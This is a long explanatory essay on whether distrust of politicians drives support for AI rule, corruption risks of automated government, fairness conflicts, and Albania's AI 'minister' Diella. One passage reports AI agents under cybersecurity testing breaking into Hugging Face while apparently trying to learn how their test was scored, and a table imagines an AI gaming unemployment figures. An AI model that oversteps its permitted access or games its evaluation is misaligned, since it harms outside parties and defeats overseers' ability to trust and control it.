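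Two Belgian experiments show how little the details of a system can matter. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told respondents about three federal AI projects to find potholes, predict tax fraud and track crowds through their phones. Everyone also read that experts had doubts about privacy and that it isn't always clear how such programs reach a decision. Some then read about safeguards, such as independent lawyers, checks for discrimination or a civil servant who reviews every result.

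The safeguards made almost no difference to trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing attitudes were far better predictors, and those who worried about privacy were consistently more negative. This fits the idea that people judge government AI by its general reputation. But it is only partial evidence for trust transfer, because Kleizen and colleagues report the role of trust in government for just one outcome. People who trusted the government were more willing to give the projects their data.

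### Distrust that favours AI

Other research suggests that people who distrust politicians see AI as a substitute. In *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders*, Spatola and MacDorman (2021) report two experiments and a follow-up in which people who were anxious about the world, or who saw political leaders as untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral, were more accepting of artificial decision-makers. Anxiety may partly explain both attitudes, since someone who thinks the world is falling apart might blame its leaders and also be more willing to try something drastic.

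An American experiment on traffic policing provides evidence about cause. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) builds on the theory that citizens view public services more favourably when officials share their background. If so, people should be keener on automation when their police force doesn't look like the people it serves.

Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* summarizes the study. In December 2019, 116 Black and 278 white Americans read an invented news story about a dangerous junction, where the local government could either post a police officer or install a red-light camera. The story included a photo of either two Black officers or two white officers, chosen at random. Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers in the photo were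 Black and 59% when they were white. The officers' race made no significant difference to white respondents' preferences.

Respondents were randomly assigned a photo, so the photo probably caused the difference. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on a very similar experiment, also stated the prediction in advance, which makes it less likely that the researchers noticed a pattern afterwards. But with about 58 Black respondents for each photo, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

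It is also unclear why the camera became more attractive. Université Laval reports that 36% of Black respondents who saw white officers ranked the chance of being searched among the two most important factors in judging whether policing is fair, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. A camera can't search a car, so some respondents may have preferred it to avoid the police, whatever they thought of its decisions.

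A red-light camera also differs greatly from AI rule, because it applies one fixed rule written by people, and a driver can usually contest the fine. The experiment shows that distrust can make people prefer a machine to a particular official, but it does not show that distrust makes them want a machine to write the traffic laws.

### How both hypotheses can be right

The evidence that distrust carries over to AI comes mostly from asking people how much they like government AI, whereas the police experiment asked them to compare a machine with a human. In a small model, distrust can make people like government AI less but still rate it higher relative to a human.

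Let *T* be how highly someone rates politicians, from 0 to 10, which also serves as their trust in government. Their rating of a government AI, *A*, is:

*A = m + kT*

Here *m* is their faith in machines, which doesn't depend on what they think of the government, and *k* is the share of their trust in government that carries over to its AI. Their preference for the AI over politicians is the difference between the two ratings:

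*A − T = m − (1 − k)T*

If *k* is between 0 and 1, a fall in *T* lowers the AI's rating but lowers the politicians' rating by more. With *m* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, the results are:

| Rating of politicians (*T*) | Rating of AI (*A*) | Preference for AI (*A − T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 0 | 2 | +2 |

A person who rates politicians at 8 rates the AI twice as high as someone who rates politicians at 2, but only the second person would choose the AI over politicians. In general, people prefer the AI when *T* is below *m*/(1 − *k*), which is 4 in this example.

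The original hypotheses correspond to different values of *k*. If *k* is 1, distrust lowers both ratings equally and has no effect on the preference. If *k* is 0, people judge the AI independently of their distrust of politicians. Distrust would make people like the AI more in absolute terms only if *k* were negative, and the British and Japanese results show no sign of that.

In the model, a person can expect little from government AI and even less from the official it would replace. This fits the seemingly conflicting results for people who fear discrimination. In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination were confident of none of the six outcomes, compared with 35% of everyone. But Black Americans were keener on a traffic camera when they saw white officers. The model fits these results only roughly, because the two studies covered different people and very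 different technologies.

The model can also explain why trust predicts optimism within countries but not between them. Suppose people in one country have an average *T* of 7 and an *m* of 1, and people in another have an average *T* of 4 and an *m* of 3. If *k* is 0.5 in both, people in the first country rate government AI at 4.5 on average, and people in the second, who trust their government less, rate it at 5. Within each country, people who trust the government more still rate its AI more highly.

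British evidence suggests that *m* is quite low. According to *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, which reports three studies, people in the UK want AI to have considerably less weight than politicians in public decisions. Yet their trust in government is low, averaging 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7 in the survey by Pickering and colleagues, or about 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the typical Briton still prefers politicians to AI, *m*/(1 − *k*) must be below 3.1. If *k* is 0.5, *m* is below about 1.6.

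Even people who prefer AI to politicians may not support giving it power. Someone who rates politicians at 2 and AI at 3 thinks both would govern badly. This person would choose AI over politicians but may well say no when asked whether AI should run the country. Such a preference therefore doesn't establish the third premise of the argument for deliberate support, which is that people find AI an acceptable alternative.

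### Results that do not fit

Respondents in Britain and Japan were asked about AI that takes decisions "for politicians". This wording seems to invite a comparison between AI and politicians, so under the model, people who trust the government should have given lower scores. In Japan they gave higher scores, which is hard to reconcile with the model.

Respondents rated a single statement, so they may have thought mostly about whether they liked the idea of AI taking decisions, rather than comparing AI with politicians. In English, at least, "for politicians" can also mean "on behalf of politicians", which describes a government handing work to its own computer. On that reading, people who trust the government would have good reason to be more supportive.

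Suppose a respondent's answer is a mixture, with weight *w* on the AI's rating and weight 1 − *w* on the comparison with politicians. Each extra point of trust then changes support by:

*wk − (1 − w)(1 − k) = w + k − 1*

With *k* at 0.5, support rises with trust if *w* is more than one half, and the two effects cancel out if *w* is exactly one half. Japanese respondents might therefore have been thinking mostly about AI, while Britons gave equal weight to the comparison. But choosing *w* after seeing the results could make the model fit almost anything, so the Japanese finding is better treated as one that the simple model got wrong.

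Populists are another difficulty for the model, which predicts that they would be among the first to prefer AI because they distrust politicians so much. König found that populists in Germany opposed it. The model includes only two possible rulers, politicians and AI, but someone who prefers AI to politicians can still reject it because they prefer a third option.

The model also assumes that the AI belongs to the government. People might extend little of their distrust of politicians to a privately owned chatbot. They might not extend much of their distrust of its maker to it either, since Tech and Social Cohesion reported that people trust chatbots more than the companies behind them. A party that wanted to replace politicians with AI would therefore do better to present the AI as independent of the state, even if the state ended up running it.

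### Why one survey cannot settle the cause

Pickering and colleagues make no causal claims from their data. A survey taken at one moment can show that trusting people are keener on AI, but several causes could produce that pattern.

Causation could run the other way, with government use of AI affecting how much people trust government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. The researchers randomly assigned each description to show either humans doing the work or AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in government averaged 3.21 after participants read about humans and 3.71 after they read about useful AI.

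Other participants read about the same benefits along with a risk, for example that the state would come to depend on AI and lose the skills to work without it. They trusted the government less than participants who read about human officials doing the work. They also felt much more strongly that people were losing control over important decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, this feeling averaged 4.14 among those who read about human officials and 5.43 among those who read that the state might become dependent on AI. Even the descriptions that mentioned only benefits raised it by about 0.4 points.

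People who expect government AI to work well may trust the government more as a result. Wuttke and colleagues note that few people have dealt directly with AI in public services, which suggests that personal experience explains little of the link so far. It could matter more as governments use AI more widely.

A third factor could also affect both attitudes. In the OECD survey, people with more education trusted their national government more and were less sceptical of its AI. Researchers can compare people with the same education, but they can't measure everything that might matter, such as general optimism.

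Acquiescence bias also makes trust transfer look stronger than it is, because people who answer almost any question positively will appear both to trust the government and to like AI.

A researcher might try to avoid this by subtracting each person's rating of politicians from their rating of AI. But that creates the opposite problem, because a low score for politicians automatically raises a person's apparent preference for AI. Even if people filled in both ratings at random, the difference would correlate at about −0.7 with trust in politicians, which would look like strong evidence for substitution.

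### An experiment that could

To find out whether distrust causes a preference for AI, researchers have to change people's trust and see whether their preference changes. Psychologists have run similar experiments on the desire for authoritarian leaders. PsyPost's *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows* describes surveys followed by three experiments with 846 Americans in total. In the first experiment, participants read one of three descriptions of a future United States. One described eroding moral values, ineffective leaders and declining social cohesion.

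Testing whether distrust leads people to prefer AI as a substitute for politicians would require a narrower text, because that description changed several things at once. One group could read an accurate report about politicians who had failed at their jobs, and another could read one about politicians who had done well. Everyone would rate politicians and a government AI with the same powers, then choose which of the two should decide.

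Suppose the average ratings came out like this:

| | Politicians | Government AI | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the good report | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| After the bad report | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |

The bad report lowered politicians' rating by 2 points and AI's by 0.8, so *k* is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4. Distrust would have made people think worse of AI but still choose it more often. The strongest form of substitution would be a rise in AI's rating after the bad report. If AI's rating had instead fallen by the full 2 points, trust would have transferred completely and distrust would give people no new reason to switch.

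These invented effects are large. A single news report might lower trust by only half a point, which would lower the AI's rating by 0.2 points if *k* is 0.4. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 2.5 points, the researchers would need roughly 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Researchers could also tell half of each group that the government runs the AI, and the other half that an independent body does. If people carry over their view of the government to the AI, *k* should be smaller for the independent AI.

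Having people read a news report can only show the effects of a brief change in trust, and years of disappointment may affect people differently. As a partial check, researchers can compare people interviewed just before and just after a real scandal that breaks during a survey. They would have to make sure the two groups were otherwise similar, since people who are easy to reach tend to answer first.

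The kind of scandal would matter too. A report about bribery might make a machine look better because a machine can't benefit from a bribe. In the model, that would raise *m* while *T* fell, and the researchers would underestimate *k*. They could check for this by comparing the report's effect with that of a report about honest but incompetent politicians. A scandal like the one in the Netherlands could have the opposite effect. According to the OECD, an AI system used by the government there led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families, which would give readers reason to think less of both the politicians and the machine.

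## The idea of a ruler that cannot be corrupted

The argument for AI rule that a bribery scandal suggests has four steps:

1. A machine has no family, friends or purse.
2. So nobody can bribe or flatter it.
3. So it applies the rules equally to everyone.
4. So its rule is fairer than a politician's.

Politicians use the argument too, as Albania's government did in 2025 when it named an AI system as a minister. The first step is close to true. Some AI agents can hold money, but none has relatives to favor. The other steps are weaker. A machine that takes no bribes offers little protection if the people who run it take them. It can't treat everyone equally until someone decides what counts as equal. Even if it applies the rules fairly, the rules may be bad, or the machine may have aims of its own.

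### Why people find it convincing

Most people who trust a machine rely on a mental shortcut instead of working through these steps. Psychologists call it the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and free of self-interest. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested a version of it, the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans.

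Their 160 participants looked for a plane ticket online with the help of a chat agent, either a human or a machine. The agent then asked for their credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. They were more willing to give them to a machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this was mainly true of people who believed strongly in the superiority of machines. For the others, the kind of agent made no difference.

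Sundar suggested that people may think machines don't gossip or try to misuse their data. He also warned that the people who run the machines could exploit this trust. For example, the owner of a fraudulent website could use a chatbot to steal visitors' money.

The shortcut can also lead people to judge machines unfavourably. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive version, that machines are more accurate than humans, from a negative one, that they can't make nuanced judgements. In their study of content moderation, which version people applied could be predicted partly from how trusting they were. So the fact that a machine ignores personal feelings can count for or against it.

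Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, looked at impartiality more directly. In the first of three experiments, 118 people imagined applying for a job at two companies, one where a personnel manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, they rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). Yet 76.7% preferred the manager. They thought a human would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm".

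The other two experiments varied what participants knew or could guess about the human's bias. The second covered hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. In the third, participants imagined being a shop manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on.

| Experiment | What participants knew about the human | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about bias | 23% |
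| Second | Biased in their favour | 37% |
| Second | Biased, but in an unknown direction | 63% |
| Second | Biased against them | 81% |
| Third | Works in a trade that respects them | 19% |
| Third | Works in a trade that looks down on them | 41% |

Bias against the participant roughly doubled support for the AI in both experiments, but a majority chose the AI only in the second. One likely reason is that participants in the second experiment were told that the computer program had no demographic preferences, which more or less grants the third step of the argument. Participants in the third experiment weren't told this, and most chose the human even when they expected to be looked down on. Claudy and colleagues also note that the choices had no real consequences.

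If these results carry over to politics, an incorruptible ruler should appeal most to people who expect politicians to favour someone else. Supporters of the governing party would have less to gain. In the Rasmussen poll, however, President Trump's strongest supporters were keener on AI control of policy than his strongest opponents, which hints at the opposite. Hiring decisions are an imperfect guide to politics, because a voter judging a pension reform may not know what outcome she wants, as a job applicant does.

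### What automation does to bribery

Research on corruption, usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, gives the argument some support. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) argue in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* that AI is impartial in principle, because algorithms have no interests of their own and don't become tired or rushed.

Supporters of rule by AI think an incorruptible ruler matters most where corruption is widespread, because the people whose job is to fight it are often corrupt themselves. A police officer might drop an investigation for a bribe, and the prosecutor who should charge the officer might want a share. Honest officials can't easily fix this from within. If an AI handled the whole process without human involvement, there would be no official to bribe.

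This is an argument about what AI could do, without any measurement of its effect on bribes. Some of the best measurements of how technology affects bribery involve a much simpler technology than AI. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) studied 1,498 small and medium-sized firms in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, where firms usually handed their tax declarations to an official in person. In an earlier survey, 32% of Tajik firms said they expected to give gifts when they met tax officials.

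The researchers randomly chose some firms to receive training in electronic filing and help registering for it. Of these, 93% started filing online, compared with 60% of the comparison group. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effects of online filing. It saved firms almost five hours a month but had no significant effect on bribes on average.

Online filing affected firms differently depending on the score the tax authority gave them for how likely they were to evade tax. Firms with low scores paid fewer bribes once they filed online, probably because officials had fewer chances to extort money from them. Firms with high scores paid twice as much tax as before. The researchers think officials had been helping these firms to underpay, and that the firms lost this help when they stopped visiting the tax office.

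Among firms that had received training and help, 22% of those with high scores stopped filing online within six months, compared with 9% of those with low scores. A year after the programme, there was no significant effect on bribes.

So automation can protect people from extortion by officials who demand money for doing their jobs. It is less effective when both sides profit from a corrupt deal, because both will look for a way round the machine. A government could make online filing compulsory, and an AI ruler would presumably not let people go back to paper forms. But then anyone who wanted a favour would have a strong reason to approach the people who run the system.

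### Bribing the people behind the machine

Something like this apparently happened at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. When goods arrive, a customs broker files a declaration for the importer, and an inspector checks it and sets the tax. A computer was supposed to assign each declaration to an inspector at random, allowing for workloads, so that brokers could not use friendship or bribes to choose who checked it.

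Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, found that some brokers nonetheless got the same inspectors far more often than chance would explain. About 10% of declarations broke the rules on random assignment. These declarations showed more signs of tax evasion than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Without the scheme, the port would have collected about 3% more tax.

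The researchers conclude that brokers were probably bribing staff in the customs IT department, the port manager or both. They never observed a payment, but IT audits, field visits and a survey of inspectors supported the inference. Customs managers suspended the head of the IT department and let an outside organisation make the random assignments with its own software.

The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they came back a few months later because IT staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching the outside organisation. They withheld 7.2% of all declarations, and these went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired with the same brokers suspiciously often before the reform.

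The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues because they had arranged to handle the most valuable cargo. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* notes that this apparent good performance made them harder to catch. A government that judged an AI only by its results could miss corruption in the same way.

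AI systems offer more places to interfere than a random draw does. Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022), in *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*, distinguish corruption through designing, manipulating and applying an AI. Imagine that an AI awards a country's road-building contracts, and one company wants to win them all:

- **Design.** The company pays the official who writes the scoring criteria to reward experience with a type of bridge that only it has built.
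- **Manipulation.** It pays a technician to delete its accidents from the data.
- **Application.** It persuades a minister to declare the largest contracts urgent, so that they bypass the AI.

Corruption is also possible without bribing the AI, because the government has to buy it from a supplier, who can bribe officials to win that contract like any other.

It isn't obvious whether corruption would be worse overall under the AI. Suppose 100 officials each award one contract, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. On average, five contracts go to the wrong company. Now suppose a single AI awards all 100, with a 5% chance that someone has corrupted its design. The average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that every contract is clean and a 5% chance that every contract is rigged. If the officials act independently, the chance that all 100 are corrupt is practically zero.

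Having one AI make every decision also removes a way of catching corruption. The researchers in Madagascar detected the scheme because some inspectors handled the same brokers much more often than their colleagues did. With a single AI, there are no other decision-makers to compare it with. However, an auditor can give an AI the same bid under two company names and see whether the answer changes, which is hard to do with an official who remembers the first bid. This test requires access to the system actually in use. Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill call for mandatory audits and transparent code and data.

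The government itself may corrupt the system. Köbis and colleagues warn that a ruler can use anti-corruption AI against opponents, particularly where courts are weak. They describe Zero Trust, a Chinese project introduced for a public workforce of over 60 million. It cross-referenced 150 protected databases to calculate how likely officials were to be corrupt. They are more hopeful about tools that citizens use to watch the government, such as Rosie, a Brazilian program that searches politicians' expense claims and posts suspicious ones on Twitter. Rosie has no authority over anyone, so the anti-corruption use of AI they find most promising is far from AI rule.

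### Two ways to treat people equally

The third step assumes that a machine will treat people equally as long as nobody interferes with it. The belief that a computer's procedure favours nobody because it applies the same calculation to everyone is sometimes called algorithmic neutrality. Its critics often point to biased data. For example, an AI that learns to predict corruption from past convictions will learn whom prosecutors chose to pursue as well as who was corrupt. Köbis and colleagues describe this problem in MARA, a Brazilian project.

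Better data would not solve a second problem, which is that two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose a city uses a program to flag benefit applications for investigation. Eastside and Westside each have 1,000 applicants. In Eastside, 400 of the applications contain false information, and in Westside 100 do. The program catches three quarters of the false applications in each district:

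| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| False applications | 400 | 100 |
| False applications that the program flags | 300 | 75 |
| Honest applications that the program flags | 100 | 25 |
| Chance that a flagged application is false | 300 of 400 = 75% | 75 of 100 = 75% |
| Chance that the program flags an honest application | 100 of 600 = 16.7% | 25 of 900 = 2.8% |

The program meets the standard that a flag should mean the same thing everywhere, because a flagged application has a 75% chance of being false in both districts. It badly fails the standard that it should make mistakes about people at the same rate wherever they live, because an honest applicant in Eastside is six times as likely to face an investigation as one in Westside.

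The city could equalise the mistakes by flagging more honest people in Westside, 150 instead of 25. But then only one in three flagged applications there would be likely to be false (75 out of 225), while in Eastside it would still be three in four. Investigators would soon learn to take flags from Westside less seriously.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of applications that are false, *s* the share of false applications that the program catches, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *f* the share of honest applications that it flags. Then:

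*f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s*

If *v* and *s* are the same in both districts and *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the program never flags an honest person or never catches any fraud. The city could equalize both *v* and *f* across the districts by letting *s* vary. But to bring Eastside's *f* down to 2.8%, the program would have to catch only 50 of the 400 false applications there, compared with 75 of 100 in Westside. Westside residents could then fairly complain that the city was ignoring fraud elsewhere.

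Nobody in this example is prejudiced or corrupt, and an equally accurate human investigator would face the same conflict. The city has to decide which kind of inequality is least bad. Politicians sometimes make such choices badly, but if an AI decides instead, the AI or its designers still have to make the same choice.

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid bias in Smart Check, a program that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. When tests showed that the program was biased, the city revised it. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a pilot with real applications, and the city abandoned the program, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the case.

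Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam worked hard to design a fair system and handed over its code and documents as soon as a reporter asked. Other governments had been much less careful. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports says that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

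Amsterdam's failure shows that good intentions and careful design aren't always enough to make a program fair, and the city learned this only by trying the program on real people. This doesn't mean that its human staff were fairer. Hilde Weerts, who researches fairness in algorithms, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because one can only really establish it after it has happened.

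The people whom such systems judge seem to trust them less than everyone else does. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much benefit recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Claudy and colleagues, in which people who expected prejudice became more favourable to the AI. But those participants imagined a disadvantage for only a few minutes, and in the second experiment they knew that the program was unbiased. Someone who has depended on a welfare office for years has no such guarantee, and may expect its software to treat her much as the office does. If so, some of the support for an impartial AI comes from people who don't expect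 it to judge them.

A lawmaking AI would also have to take political positions. A language model learns from human-written text and from people's ratings of its answers, so it can lean towards one party even if nobody bribes it. Developers can train it to avoid taking sides in conversation, but an AI that sets inheritance tax has to choose a rate, and any rate, including zero, will fit some voters' principles better than others'.

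### Incorruptible, impartial, accountable and aligned

Some of the worst rulers have wanted very little for themselves, which weakens the last step of the argument, where greed is the main thing wrong with rulers. Maximilien Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution, was known as "the Incorruptible", and he helped direct the Terror, in which thousands died on the guillotine.

An AI can likewise pursue an aim without a financial motive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that aim, and bribery played no part in it.

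"Incorruptible" can therefore describe a ruler that people have good reason to fear. The word tends to suggest three other virtues, but an AI can lack any one of the four and have the rest:

| Property | What it means | An AI that lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Incorruptible | Nobody can buy its decisions, directly or through the people who run it | It governs well, but its technicians would change a setting for money if someone offered |
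| Impartial | It favours nobody for reasons that shouldn't count | It gives the governing party's home region more money for roads, as parliament openly instructed |
| Accountable | The people subject to it can get an explanation, and can correct or remove it | It applies the tax laws evenly and as intended, but nobody can challenge a decision |
| Aligned | It pursues the aims that its developers and users intended | It cuts unemployment figures by making every claim equally tedious, until voters remove it |

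The evidence for these properties is uneven. The experiments on hiring show that people think AI is impartial, not that it is. The Tajik study measured bribes, but it examined online forms rather than an AI. None of this research tested whether an AI would pursue the aims people gave it.

The first and third properties also conflict. If an official can overrule the AI, a company can try to bribe that official. Removing every such person makes the AI harder to corrupt, which is why Köbis and colleagues see promise in leaving humans out of the process. They also acknowledge that giving an AI this much autonomy removes established checks and balances. Madagascar's managers could suspend the head of the IT department, and Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check, only because people still had authority over the machines.

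A country can take a middle course by giving the power to overrule an AI to people who are hard to bribe, either because there are many of them or because they have to act in public. A company might pay a clerk to change one decision without anyone noticing. Bribing a panel of judges who must publish their reasons is harder, and bribing most of an electorate is harder still.

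## AI candidates and Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania became the first country to name an AI as a government minister, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money, and promised that tenders would be "100%" free of corruption. Elsewhere, a few people have run for office promising to let an AI decide for them, though in every case so far a human would have kept the legal power.

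### From chatbot to minister

The AI is called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for official documents. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to an ABC Color (2026) review of its first year as minister. On screen, it appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. It has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own.

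In August 2025, Rama suggested having an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister (Newsit, 2026). He had already won his fourth term in May, so Albanians never voted on the idea, and Diella's promotion isn't evidence that they wanted it.

Procurement was an obvious place to start. The European Commission regularly criticises corruption in procurement in its annual reports on Albania, and Rama has promised that the country will join the EU by 2030. According to an El País report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, he told The New York Times that fair dealing isn't easy in "a nation of cousins" where everyone knows someone. He argued that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee.

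Parliament approved the new cabinet on 18 September. In a prerecorded speech played during the session, Diella's avatar said it was there to help people, not replace them, and had "no personal ambition or interests" (quoted in Global Finance's *AI Minister Albania*). It also promised decisions free of favouritism and nepotism. But Rama said his government wasn't delegating final decisions to Diella, only the rapid processing of data.

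That makes Diella an adviser, the lowest rung on the ladder of authority. Companies could still bribe the officials who decide, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of 100% freedom from corruption.

### Who answers for its decisions

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Would it be the programmer?

In law, the appointment amounted to much less than the title suggests. Two presidential decrees appointing Prime Minister Rama and his cabinet also made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of AI. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those clauses. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law.

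On 8 October 2026, a majority of the court dismissed the request. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which considers three grounds on which the court might have heard the case:

1. The court can review general rules, but these clauses concerned only one person, Rama.
2. It can settle disputes over powers between institutions, but the opposition members were not a party to such a dispute, and it did not directly affect them.
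3. It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella didn't hold one.

An odd consequence of the third point is that the government can go on calling Diella a minister, while the court can't check whether Diella is qualified to be one, because legally there is no such minister. In the full ruling, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Diella isn't a ministry either, because it lacks a ministry's organisation, assets and legal liability. ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке* stresses that the court never decided whether the appointment was constitutional.

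The court ruled against the opposition but shared its main concern. It held that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that whoever legally holds a power remains responsible for what an AI does in exercising it. Where an AI's results could affect people's rights, the court also wanted a clear legal basis, human supervision and a way to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

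Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions, so presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped after its first point, because the opposition had not asked about the other two points.

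The ruling makes it difficult for Albania to introduce AI rule by decree. The government would need at least a new law to make an AI's decisions legally final, and by the dissenters' reasoning, an ordinary law might not be enough to give an AI a minister's powers.

It also answers the opposition's question in principle, but according to ABC Color, the government never named a person to be accountable for Diella's decisions. Suppose Diella ranks ten bids to build a road, an official approves the top one, and it later emerges that a technician had altered the data. The official is responsible, although she may have had no way of noticing the change. Her right to reject the result might have meant as little in practice as it did for the clerks in Polish job centres.

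### The agency behind Diella

By February 2026, AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect them of rigging tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The alleged bribes included wine boxes full of cash, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court had convicted any of the suspects when the network published its investigation.

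The tender for Diella's development was not among the suspicious ones. A year after Diella became a minister, ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for fraud.

The charges are a serious problem for Rama's argument, even though they don't show that Diella is corrupt, because AKSHI decides what data Diella receives and who can change its code. If prosecutors are right, the government had Diella built by an agency whose managers were selling contracts.

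One part of the case also suggests that a program like Diella could miss intimidation. The technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe said that in August 2025, men whose car had a police siren seized him, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him. They wanted him to withdraw his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the same criminal group organised the kidnapping. A program that checks tenders would have recorded only that a company had withdrawn its complaints, which companies also do for innocent reasons.

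Politicians also kept control over what happens when prosecutors accuse a cabinet member, and even good analysis of bids would not have changed that. Digi24 reports that Rama was refusing to let parliament lift the immunity of his deputy prime minister, whom prosecutors accuse of breaking the rules on equal treatment in public tenders.

### The actress

Diella's face and voice come from the Albanian actress Anila Bisha, who recorded them for the e-Albania assistant. Her contract ran until 31 December 2025. She says she never agreed to play a minister and learned from a television news programme that she had become one.

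In early 2026, Bisha sued the cabinet, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company that had worked on the project. She also asked the court to stop them from using her image until it ruled. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court, Newsit reports.

Bisha told DW that she had worried about what her digital double would say in parliament. ABC Color reports that she has also been harassed since the avatar's promotion. She had no influence over the government's decisions, but hers was the only human face associated with them. A realistic avatar can therefore make software seem more like a minister than it is and confuse people about who is responsible.

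### What Diella has done so far

Diella's role in tenders was still unclear in September 2026, according to ABC Color's account of an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

On 17 November, 14 months after announcing Diella's appointment, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. According to his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits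 and the evaluation of bids. The government agency added that people would still make the decisions. A second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", is to join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

Diella is used much more in its original job. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the avatar, in a video message shown at the same presentation, claimed more than 3 million interactions with citizens and help in issuing over 160,000 documents since January 2025. A new version, then 17 days old, was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. These are the government's own figures, and they measure demand for help with official forms, not support for letting Diella award contracts.

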